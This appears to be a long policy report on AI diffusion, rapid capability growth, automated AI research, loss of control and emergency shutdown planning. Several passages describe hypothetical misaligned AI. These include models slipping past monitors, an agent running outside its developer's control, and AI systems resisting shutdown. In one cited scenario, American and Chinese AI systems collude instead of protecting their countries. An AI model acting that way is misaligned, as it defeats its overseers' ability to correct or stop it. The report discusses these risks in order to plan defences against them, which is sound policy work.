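His explanation centres on what he calls skill infrastructure, meaning the education and training that produce large numbers of competent engineers. A factory owner who wants to use a new machine needs someone who can adapt it to the factory's products, and rarely needs a famous scientist. Close links between universities and industry help, because teachers learn what companies need and companies hear about new methods. In Britain's industrial revolution, mechanics' institutes provided some of this training through evening lectures. For computers, universities created computer science degrees.

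In the late nineteenth century, Germany had the world's best chemists, and its companies dominated synthetic dyes. Yet the United States became the most productive economy, contrary to what the leading-sector theory would predict. Ding attributes much of this to machine tools, which cut metal parts precisely enough to be interchangeable. American manufacturers used them to make guns, then sewing machines, bicycles and cars. New colleges trained mechanical engineers in large numbers, and engineering societies agreed on standard sizes for parts such as screws. American companies also applied basic chemical processes across many industries, even though German chemists had made more of the discoveries.

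In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a roundtable on Ding's book, Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) mostly accept that scholars have paid too much attention to invention. The main criticism is that Ding's theory works only in hindsight. Daniel Drezner objects that nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will be general-purpose. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen add that Ding doesn't specify which training systems work, so he risks calling a system effective because the technology spread.

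Ding replies that researchers can spot likely candidates early, for instance by counting how many different kinds of patent mention a technology. He accepts that he hasn't specified the right institutions. For AI, that is the more serious gap, because few people doubt that AI has many uses, but a government that wants to follow Ding's advice has to know what to pay for.

Wei and Solingen also ask whether AI might replace workers so quickly that it drives its own spread. If a model can adapt itself to a factory's products, a country needs fewer engineers to adapt it, and Ding's mechanism matters less.

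The theory also rests on only a few cases, each with rival explanations. In the same roundtable, David Kang argues that Japan failed to overtake the United States in the 1990s mainly because it had far fewer people. Ding answers that Japan's economy still reached 71 per cent the size of America's. Population could also explain the German case, since the United States had about 76 million people in 1900 and Germany about 56 million.

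### What adoption needs besides AI

In their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should invest in complements of automation, things that become more valuable as machines do more of the work. Companies tend to spend too little on them because others get much of the benefit. For instance, a company that trains its bookkeeper to use AI may lose the bookkeeper to a competitor.

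Open government data is among the cheapest complements to AI adoption. When the US Geological Survey made its Landsat satellite images free in 2008, downloads rose within a few years from a few dozen images a day to several thousand. The change cost little because the images already existed. Digitising paper records usually costs more, because a court or hospital has to scan them, correct the errors and decide who may see what before AI can do much with them.

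Power supply matters for using AI models as well as training them, because every chatbot answer uses electricity in a data centre. A more reliable grid therefore helps both AI developers and their customers. It also helps companies that never use AI, so improving the grid is close to a no-regret policy.

Small firms need a different kind of help. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) charts American survey data in which 40.7 per cent of businesses with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with 23.8 per cent of those with 20 to 49. A small firm often has nobody who can spend a month finding out which tool works. The United States has long sent advisers to farms, and its Manufacturing Extension Partnership does something similar for small factories.

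*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (Vinsel, 2026) describes adoption as a social process in which most people wait until early adopters have shown that a tool is useful. People abandon tools that don't work for them, regardless of how they were advertised. A government can subsidise a million software licences and find a year later that few people use them, so it would probably do better to pay for demonstrations and advice first.

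Workers who expect to lose their income have good reason to resist AI. Unemployment insurance and retraining make adoption more acceptable to them, and Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to compensate people who lose out from automation. Singer suggests in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that China may be the first country to face the labour-market problems of rapid adoption, and that Western governments should study how it copes.

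### Three programmes

China has the most ambitious plan, "AI Plus", which its cabinet issued in August 2025 (State Council, 2025). It aims to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, welfare, government and international cooperation. Its targets are a "penetration rate" above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030. The plan covers most of the complements above, including data, computing, training and help for workers whose jobs are at risk. The State Council also tells officials to improve the rules for tolerating failed trials, which is wise if the government wants honest reports of the results.

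The headline target is weaker than it sounds because it covers both AI agents and "smart terminals", which elsewhere in the plan include phones, cars, computers and home devices. The State Council doesn't define penetration, so China might get much of the way to the target as people replace old phones. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, calls the targets "aspirational goals rather than actionable KPIs" and treats them as signals to officials and companies about where to direct their efforts.

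Ministries have set more concrete goals. One plan would put AI development platforms in more than 20,000 large software companies by 2028, according to *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026). The manufacturing plan, which CSET translated as *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, includes a goal of 1,000 model enterprises. China has also opened more than 30 pilot bases where companies can test uses of AI, according to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026).

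The State Council promises public money and "patient capital" but does not say how much. Singer (2025), in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, doubts there will be enough. Venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in a year, to $4.7 billion in the second quarter of 2025, and many local governments are in debt. During an earlier campaign to spread internet services, the apps already worked and companies mainly needed money to attract users, but a hospital may need years of development before AI fits its records, rules and working habits.

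American policy has no comparable target. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 identifies slow adoption, especially by large, established organisations, as a bottleneck. It proposes places where companies can test AI under regulators' supervision and clearer tax treatment for employers who pay for AI training. But the plan provides no money, so its effect depends on agencies' budgets and on companies.

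The EU wants 75 per cent of its businesses to use cloud computing, big data or AI by 2030, so a company can count towards the target without using any AI. In October 2025 the European Commission launched a strategy called Apply AI, with about €1 billion for adoption in industries such as health care and manufacturing. That is about €30 for each of the EU's roughly 30 million businesses, although the EU also funds a network of advice centres for small firms.

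### What counts as using AI

None of the three programmes has published a result that anyone could fairly compare with the others.

| Who is counted | Share using AI | What counts as use |
|---|---|---|
| China's "key industries", late 2026 | Over 80% | Not defined |
| Larger Chinese manufacturers, December 2026 | Over 30% | Adoption of "AI technologies", not defined further |
| All US businesses, September–October 2026 | 24.6% | Use in any business function in the previous two weeks |
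| EU businesses with at least 10 employees, 2025 | 20% | Use of at least one technology on a list |
| Firms in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia, early 2026 | 69% | A senior executive reports that the firm actively uses AI |

The two Chinese figures appeared in state media within three days of each other. Xinhua got the first from the planning commission. The second comes from an industry ministry official quoted in Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). Both could be true if, for example, the commission counts an industry once some of its companies use AI. The ministry's figure is more useful because it at least refers to firms.

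AI use among American businesses has risen since November 2025, when it was 17.3 per cent, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Much of the earlier growth in measured adoption came from a change in the wording of the survey question. The Census Bureau used to ask whether a business had used AI to produce goods or services, and about 10 per cent said yes in late 2025. When it asked about any business function instead, the share jumped to about 18 per cent, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026).

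The highest Western figure comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives. The executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported that it had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three.

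Most of these surveys count users, but how much a country benefits depends on what people do with the technology. Executives may see little effect because general-purpose technologies take a long time to produce benefits, as Ding would predict, or because many firms have found nothing very valuable to do with AI. The adoption figures don't show which explanation is right. Arcesati suggests measuring output per worker in each industry instead, which would be slower but much harder to inflate.

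### Jackson's case for endurance

Output per worker still leaves out some of the harm that AI does to other people. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, published by the research organisation RAND in July, Jackson (2026) argues that countries should compete on net benefit, or what remains after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption.

Jackson starts from the five races that Kahl and Mitre identified. Countries compete to develop AGI, to bring AI into their economies, to bring it into their armed forces, and to dominate the global market for AI technology, and they try to avoid a contest in cutting safety that ends in a large disaster. Jackson expects the winner to receive benefits and incur costs over many years, whereas most discussion treats these races as sprints with a prize at the end. Ding similarly distinguishes a sprint to advanced AI from a marathon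 of adoption, but does not consider how accidents would affect the marathon.

Jackson expects accidents to keep happening, based on an argument by the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied systems such as nuclear power stations. Perrow argued that some serious failures are inevitable, even with good safety equipment, when the parts of a system interact in complicated ways and there is little time to correct mistakes. Companies are now adding AI agents, which act quickly and sometimes unpredictably, to systems of this kind.

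Countries can still limit the damage when AI systems fail. If an agent that buys parts for a factory placed thousands of orders instead of one, a limit on orders per hour would contain the problem, and so would staff who can still do the job by hand. Jackson wants similar "firebreaks" in power grids and data centres, so that one company's mistake doesn't spread to everyone connected to it. He points out that neither American nor Chinese strategy treats the ability to contain accidents as a source of national advantage, although both mention AI risks.

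In Jackson's main illustration, a country that loses the sprint but has 5 per cent lower accident costs eventually overtakes the winner. It does so quickly because he sets the costs almost as high as the benefits. Suppose AI brings each country 100 a year and accidents cost the leader 90, leaving it 10. A rival with 5 per cent lower costs keeps 14.5. If it starts two years later, its total gains match the leader's about six and a half years after the leader started. If accidents cost the leader only 10, the rival keeps 90.5 a year to the leader's 90, and catching up takes more than 360 years.

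Jackson acknowledges that the incidents so far have been fairly cheap and have mostly hurt the people and organisations that caused them. On that evidence, a 5 per cent saving on accidents would be useful but would hardly decide a contest between great powers. His argument is much stronger if accidents get more expensive as agents spread, or if one country is far better than another at containing them.

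### A late start with fewer accidents

Suppose preparation greatly reduces losses from AI accidents. Before those losses, AI brings each of two countries benefits worth 100 a year. The first adopts it immediately and loses 40 a year to accidents, so it nets 60. The second spends two years preparing, then loses only 10 a year and nets 90. After six years, both have gained 360 (6 × 60 and 4 × 90), and from then on the second country is ahead.

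If each country's net benefit grows by 50 per cent a year from its own start, the first country's benefit will have risen from 60 to 60 × 1.5² = 135 a year by the time the second starts at 90. Because both then grow at the same rate, the second country's annual benefit stays at two thirds of the first's, and the gap between their totals keeps widening.

The growth rate decides the result:

| Growth in net benefit | When the late starter catches up |
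|---|---|
| None | 6 years |
| 10% a year | About 8 years |
| 20% a year | About 14 years |
| 25% a year or more | Never |

The late starter's yearly benefit is one and a half times as large at the same stage, so it can catch up only if the leader grows by less than half during the two-year delay, or less than about 22 per cent a year. Jackson's illustration holds each country's costs constant and leaves out compounding, which is the main reason holders of the race view care about being first. He therefore shows that endurance can beat speed when an early lead doesn't compound, but not that this condition holds.

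The assumption that each country's growth begins from its own start also matters. It fits growth that comes from a country's own experience, such as workers learning to use AI well. But if the growth comes from better models that anyone can buy or download, the second country gets the improved technology as soon as it begins. It then starts at 90 × 1.5² = 202.5 a year and overtakes the leader's total in just under four years, sooner than with no growth. Fast progress can therefore help either country, depending on whether the improvements spread.

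Open-weight models trail closed ones by months, which suggests that much of the technology spreads. Skills and reorganised workplaces spread more slowly, so a country that delays all adoption for two years gives up some learning that it can't get later by downloading a model. It could avoid much of this loss by delaying only the uses where mistakes are dangerous and starting early on the rest.

For the early starter to stay ahead, compounding also has to last. If each country's benefit grows by 50 per cent for only five years and then levels off, the late starter overtakes in the tenth year. But the leader could use its advantage before then, for instance by building weapons the other country can't match. The calculations can't rule this out because they treat benefits as money.

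### An alternative to racing, or another race?

Supporters of adoption often describe it as a race. Ding writes that the United States is well placed to win the "AI diffusion race", and Jackson's title includes the word "winning". The language of racing reflects Ding's theory, which explains why one great power overtakes another. A government that accepts the theory has a reason to care how fast its rival adopts AI.

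Still, an adoption contest is less dangerous than a race to build superintelligence. If AI helps an American hospital treat patients faster, the patients benefit even if Chinese hospitals do better. No country needs to fear that a rival will suddenly gain lasting control by reaching 90 per cent adoption. Companies can also learn from foreign companies' mistakes, so adopting later is sometimes an advantage.

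The contest could still become reckless if governments reward officials for meeting adoption targets, because officials would then have a reason to count every phone toward them and to approve systems that nobody has tested properly. The economist Zhu Keli told Xinhua that mining, energy, manufacturing and logistics could adopt AI first, while education, health care and public administration should avoid rushing. This advice is sensible, but a single national target gives officials little reason to follow it.

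Adoption also can't meet every aim of the race view. A government that fears a rival's weapons or hackers will still want to know what the most advanced models can do, even if its small businesses use AI well. To keep the economic contest safe, a government could publish output per worker and the cost of AI accidents alongside its adoption figures, and let ministries miss their targets when trials go badly.

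## What happens to these policies if capabilities arrive within a few years

Training civil servants, replacing old hospital equipment and passing a law on synthetic DNA all take years. If AI improves quickly, governments may finish this work too late. How much that matters depends on what fast progress brings:

- *Faster misuse:* AI remains a tool, but criminals and hostile states get much stronger versions of it every few months.
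- *Automated research:* AI does so much of the work of improving AI that progress itself speeds up, mostly inside a few companies.
- *Strong AGI:* AI can do virtually everything top human experts can do, at least as well and faster and cheaper. This makes loss of control possible, meaning that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them.

Faster misuse has begun, and so has automated research to some extent. Strong AGI does not exist yet.

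### How fast AI is improving

METR gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people doing the same work. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. The best public models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now have one of up to 27 hours.

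At that rate, task length grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/3.6) in *m* months. A two-year programme spans about 6.7 doublings, or roughly hundredfold growth if the trend holds. A government that started one today would finish it when models could do tasks of about 2,700 hours, well over a year of full-time work. The same formula shows how far AI would advance during some of the jobs that defenders and regulators have to do:

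| Job | Time needed | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Installing a patch, at the median speed | 43 days | 1.3 times |
| Bringing the new US policy on DNA screening fully into force | 10 months from December 2026 | 7 times |
| Developing a vaccine as fast as for COVID-19 | 11 months | 8 times |
| Starting the EU's rules for AI in regulated products | 20 months from December 2026 | 47 times |

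A slower trend would make a big difference. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that software time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, they would grow at most 16-fold in two years. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March this looked far too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. METR's latest figure of 27 hours is close to the original guess, although METR now uses harder tasks. The estimate for Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours, so a single model's score is weak evidence about the trend.

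A hundredfold increase in task length would not mean a hundred times as much harm. The 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, which are the easiest kind to train models on. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration since 2024, though possibly a smaller one on work that is harder to check. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

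Models also do worse on real work than on tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The forecast length of tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure works out at about 12 minutes. Anthropic has not published comparable data, so its models could be further ahead.

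Unreliability protects people from some uses of AI more than others. A hospital can't let a model treat patients if it gets one case in five wrong, but a hacker can often see at once whether an attack has worked and, if it hasn't, try again. If each attempt independently has a 20 per cent chance of success, ten attempts give an 89 per cent chance that at least one works. But in biology, each failed attempt could use up an attacker's scarce materials and weeks of laboratory work.

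### AI's share of AI research

In September OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though people still set the research priorities.

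OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reports that in October the agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23 per cent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for running models.

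The work people still have to do limits how much AI can speed up research. If AI did 46 per cent of all research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go 1.85 times as fast. If AI did 99 per cent, it would go 100 times as fast, so the last few tasks that only people can do greatly affect the overall speed.

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI and finds no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

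Five days after METR published this, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, moved its forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. The term means, roughly, AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers if it could have only one or the other. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029.

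That is a large change to base on an estimate whose best evidence is mostly redacted. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that AI was advancing at about 65 per cent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75 per cent. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) also acknowledges that nobody knows what time horizon a model would need to replace human programmers.

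Automated research might not lead to runaway progress. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a loop in which better models do more research and more research produces better models. If the first improvement is worth 10 points and each improvement leads to another that is 80 per cent as large, the gains shrink and add up to only 50 points. If each improvement leads to one that is 20 per cent larger, the gains keep growing until something else limits them. Davidson thinks METR's findings make early automation much more likely, but strengthen the case for runaway growth only moderately. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow the loop.

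### The boldest adopters

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. The AI Futures Project replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the two are looking at the most cautious adopters, while the boldest will determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals were slow to buy sepsis software, but doctors began asking ChatGPT about their cases without waiting for hospital approval. The group cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used it for clinical decisions, and a survey in which 51 per cent of government employees used AI at least several times a week.

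The AI Futures Project's argument depends mostly on how AI companies, officials and the armed forces use AI. AI companies know how to use their own models and face little regulation in doing so. An official can ask a chatbot to help design a policy in one sitting. In 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, over a year earlier than in the group's scenario. The group also doubts that companies will be careful. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update, and millions of people kept using it.

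The surveys are the weaker part of this argument. A doctor can ask AI for a second opinion without the hospital reorganizing its work around AI, and most of the executives surveyed about AI adoption saw no effect on productivity. The point about AI companies is much stronger, and OpenAI's figures support it.

Kapoor and Narayanan answer that limits outside the AI system remain, however fast a laboratory works. They expect AI to need a lot of real-world experience before it can do everything people do. The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so AI that learned as efficiently would need much less experience than today's models. Faster learning would help with tasks like driving, but it would not shorten a drug trial, which takes as long as the patients take to get better or worse.

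In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote, Narayanan (2026) argued that the normal technology view is correct and useful "unless and until" some future discontinuity occurs, for instance through AI that improves itself. He takes self-improving AI seriously, but does not expect a laboratory milestone that suddenly puts everyone out of work.

A government would struggle to tell when this condition had been met. The AI Futures Project doesn't predict a discontinuity either, only continuous progress that becomes extremely fast. A government that waited for a sudden break might never see one, even if the AI Futures Project is right.

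Slow adoption by ordinary organisations delays AI's economic benefits and the protection of likely targets, but it doesn't delay attackers or AI companies. Rapid AI progress with slow adoption by most organisations may be fairly good for jobs, but it is very bad for resilience.

### What the two sides agree on

At a workshop in July 2025, several people from both sides looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none. One of them, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, then brought Kapoor and Narayanan together with Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project. They described what they agreed on in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk.

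They all expect AI to be at least as important as the internet. They also agree that AI is broadly a normal technology before strong AGI, but that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it were developed and deployed within the next decade. Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect that to happen so soon. If it did, they say, their view would have failed or stopped being useful, though it might survive a more gradual route to strong AGI.

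Both sides support many of the same policies:

- Developers should explain their safety measures, and independent auditors should test models during and after training.
- Governments should protect whistleblowers and outside researchers, and hire enough experts to follow what AI companies are doing.
- Governments should help AI spread through the economy, without forcing it into everything.
- Current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.
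- Companies should fund research on alignment, which means training AI to behave as people intend. Since nobody has solved this problem, people should treat every system as possibly misaligned and have other ways to control it.
- Governments should watch for rapid improvements that a company keeps secret, and information about capabilities and incidents should reach the public quickly.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect controls other than alignment to remain useful, while the others expect them to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Anthropic's redactions to METR's review have already tested the two sides' agreement on secrecy, and both ought to find the redactions worrying.

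Some of their shared expectations have held up better than others:

| Expectation in 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI could beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | On course, since AI has largely solved many of them |
| AI could still fail at chores like booking a flight at the end of 2029 | Plausible, given how unreliable models are at real work |
| People will still do most jobs in early 2029 | Holding so far |
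| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | Still open, but the AI Futures Project now expects superhuman AI researchers in 2027 |
| AI will not independently discover new science by early 2029 | Already wrong for mathematics |

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. Mathematical research doesn't require patients or a factory, so the result does little to weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about outside limits. But it shows that AI can exceed both sides' expectations in a field where those limits are weak, as they also are in hacking.

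The AI Futures members also disagreed with each other about when strong AGI would arrive. Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035, so even they thought arrival by 2027 was earlier than the most likely outcome.

### Testing each policy

The verdicts below assume that governments act about as fast as they have so far. A deliberate slowdown in AI development could change some of these verdicts.

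| Policy | Faster misuse | Automated research | Strong AGI and possible loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tools for cyber defenders | Still helps | Helps too late where patching is slow | May do harm if the tools are misaligned |
| Respirators, cleaner air and DNA screening | Still helps | Still helps if already in place | Still helps against biological attacks |
| Open-weight models | May do harm at the frontier | May do harm | May do harm |
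| Incident reporting and whistleblower protection | Still helps | Still helps if it covers unreleased models | Helps too late unless near misses come first |
| Sector-by-sector rules | Still helps with lawful uses | Helps too late | Helps too late |
| Government expertise and testing | Still helps | Still helps if officials can see unreleased models | Still helps if officials can act in time |
| AI in public services and the economy | Still helps | Helps too late | May do harm by making AI hard to switch off |
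| Plans for running essential services without AI | Still helps | Still helps | Still helps if people can regain control |

Most of these policies would still be useful if misuse developed faster, though defenders would have less time before each new capability spread. They are less suited to automated research, because the important events happen inside companies, where most sector regulators have no role. Retraining programmes would also be less effective, since the jobs people trained for could change before they finished.

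Defensive AI tools look least promising under strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to monitor the balance between attack and defence, which assumes that the defender's AI acts in the defender's interest. The AI Futures Project objects that if both sides' systems are misaligned, there may be no defence. In the worst branch of its scenario, American and Chinese AI systems make a deal with each other instead of protecting their countries. Patches already installed and proofs checked by a separate program would still be useful.

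Open models would help defenders and limit the power of a few companies in any of these futures, but they get the worst ratings because nobody can recall them once they are released. If a leading model could automate AI research, releasing its weights would let many more groups speed up their own work, and governments would have to watch all of them. The AI Futures Project also questions whether spreading AI widely makes it easier to respond to surprises. It asks whether a government could tighten sanctions on terrorists faster in a world with a few large banks or one with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

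The group expects companies' closed models to become dangerous long before open ones do, so it would rather concentrate on the closed models. It doesn't want to ban open models while leaving closed ones alone. On that view, whether governments can see what companies are building matters more than the decision about open models.

### Keeping society running through an emergency shutdown

Resilience can still be useful after people lose control of AI, because preparation can reduce the harm in cases where control can be regained. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses a definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report that includes such cases. Under that definition, loss of control means that AI systems are operating outside anyone's control and regaining it is either extremely costly or impossible.

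To regain control, leaders might have to shut down computer networks or even the electricity supply. People who depend on medical equipment could die, and shops could run out of food. Leaders who expected this might hesitate until it was too late. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to prepare society for a shutdown, partly so that leaders will dare to order one.

Suppose a shutdown would cause harm *C*, while doing nothing would cause harm *H* with probability *p*. If the shutdown is sure to work, a leader who compares only expected harm should order it when *p* × *H* exceeds *C*. With *H* at 1,000 and *C* at 100, that means ordering it when *p* is above 10 per cent. If preparation cuts *C* to 20, the threshold falls to 2 per cent, and a false alarm does only a fifth as much damage.

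Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody can reliably estimate the probability *p*. Preparation is still useful because it makes a shutdown less harmful, and therefore easier to justify whatever the value of *p*.

Gruetzemacher thinks food is probably the easiest place to start. Researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, though no country has acted on their findings. Food deliveries depend on computers, so an outage of a few days could cause serious shortages. A government could keep food stocks near where people live and make sure shops can sell them without electronic payments.

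Medicines and power need similar plans. A pharmacy could keep a paper list of the patients who need insulin, and a hospital could store more fuel for its generators. Cold regions would need a way to heat homes if the gas supply failed in winter. Most of these measures are no-regret policies because they would also help after a cyberattack or a severe storm.

Government also has to keep working when the networks are down. Officials need to be able to meet, give lawful orders and tell the public what is happening. Gruetzemacher argues that a recovery that restored infrastructure but concentrated power would be inadequate. The public does not know whether American emergency plans could cope with a national loss of infrastructure, and Gruetzemacher suspects they may not be robust.

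He also suggests that good preparation could deter an AI system from trying to take control, because leaders would be more willing to shut it down. This is speculative, since it assumes the system would weigh its chances much as a cautious human enemy would. Food stocks don't help leaders detect a loss of control, and they are of little use if an AI system can prevent the shutdown.

Loss of control can also happen by accident. One of Gruetzemacher's examples is a society that depends on AI for so long that people lose the skills to manage without it. Economy-wide adoption makes this more likely, and it makes a shutdown more disruptive even if every system works as intended. If a hospital's staff have forgotten how to schedule operations by hand, switching off the AI will immediately delay treatment. Hospitals already test their backup generators, and they could similarly practise working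 for a day without AI.

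## Combining resilience with temporary limits on AI development

Narayanan and Kapoor advise policymakers to stay ready to change course in case AI turns out not to be a normal technology. To do that, officials have to know in advance what evidence would change their minds, who would judge it and which legal powers they could then use. They may also have to act early, because a government that later restricts open-weight models can't recall the ones already released.

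### What should trigger a change

Triggers fit Narayanan and Kapoor's approach better than forecasts do, because officials can check whether something has happened without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, recommends watching how much of the work of developing new models AI does, and whether people are getting better at monitoring these systems. A government could turn these and other warning signs into rules. The thresholds here are only illustrations:

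| Evidence | Who would probably see it first | Response agreed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| A model doubles novices' success at the laboratory work needed to make a virus | The developer or a government testing institute | Keep the weights private and speed up DNA screening |
| AI triples the speed of research at a leading company | Evaluators inside the company | Make new models wait before they do AI research |
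| Models often slip past monitors in realistic tests | The developer or a testing institute | Stop sensitive internal uses until monitoring improves |
| An agent runs outside its developer's control | The developer or a victim | Isolate the affected networks |

Even clear rules would require a lot of judgement. The 2025 laboratory trial of novices was too small to rule out a doubling, so the first trigger would need a much larger one. Research speed is also hard to measure. METR reports that much of the confidential evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine them.

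The companies now mostly make these judgements about themselves. An independent agency would have less reason to explain away a warning, but it would need access to the confidential evidence. It would also need a rule for unclear cases. For instance, if evaluators could not agree that a company was below a threshold, the agency could treat the threshold as crossed for 60 days while they collected more data. This would cause some false alarms, but keeping the limit short would make them less disruptive.

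### Powers that have to exist first

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei (2026) argued that transparency is no longer enough. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed safety rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the worst risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that make developers disclose their safety procedures and serious incidents. Lawmakers could use these disclosures to write narrower rules later.

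Amodei thinks that time has come. He regards Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills as proof that AI models now matter to national security, and expects biological risks to follow soon. He wants the US government to regulate frontier models as it does aircraft, with mandatory testing and the power to block or reverse a release.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators with employee-like access. It would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and let the government pace frontier development. The government could block a company from using a model internally as well as from selling it, which would cover unreleased models like the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei argues for creating these powers early because Congress can take several years to act, and AI could change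 completely in that time.

The United States has no such law. Six AI companies signed an accord at the White House in September that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. Their prospects may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Democratic leaders have called for a bill but may face resistance from the White House, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

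Critics fear that such powers will keep growing. Kapoor and Narayanan expect each leaky restriction to lead to another, and blocking a model before it has hurt anyone is an extraordinary intervention by their definition. The economic historian Robert Higgs described a "ratchet" in which governments expand during a crisis and shrink only partway back afterwards. For example, President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and his successors renewed it for more than four decades.

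An expiry date is a weak safeguard if the official who uses a power can also renew it. Congress could let an agency block a model for 90 days, but require it to publish its reasons and get a court's approval for any extension. Amodei also wants a defined process, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk is so poor. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, still supports the power to block models because it doesn't trust companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

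### How much time each limit buys

*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, a RAND paper by Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), argues that to benefit from AI, people need both a society in which humans keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI and enough stability between rival powers to build it. Resilience contributes mainly to such a society and limits on AI mainly to stability, but the researchers consider the two interdependent.

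The limits on offer differ greatly in how much time they buy. The estimates for training pauses and waiting periods come from Lifland.

| Limit | Time gained | What it needs | Effect on resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving defenders a model before its wide release | Weeks or months | Vetted users and secure weights | Strengthens it, since defenders can use the model |
| A six-week pause in one company's pretraining | 2–3 days | A decision by that company | Very little effect |
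| A wait before new models do AI research | About 2 weeks to 5 months | Checks on internal use | Strengthens it if defenders use the time |
| Shared capability limits | As long as they hold | A measure that is hard to game, and agreement among rivals | Strengthens it if the limits depend on defences |
| A US-China agreement on chips | Possibly more than a decade | Chip tracking and inspections | Buys the most time, but centralises control of AI |

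Toner's short, targeted delays belong in the first row. They are the easiest to combine with resilience because defenders get a better tool as well as more time.

### Anthropic's pause and waiting period

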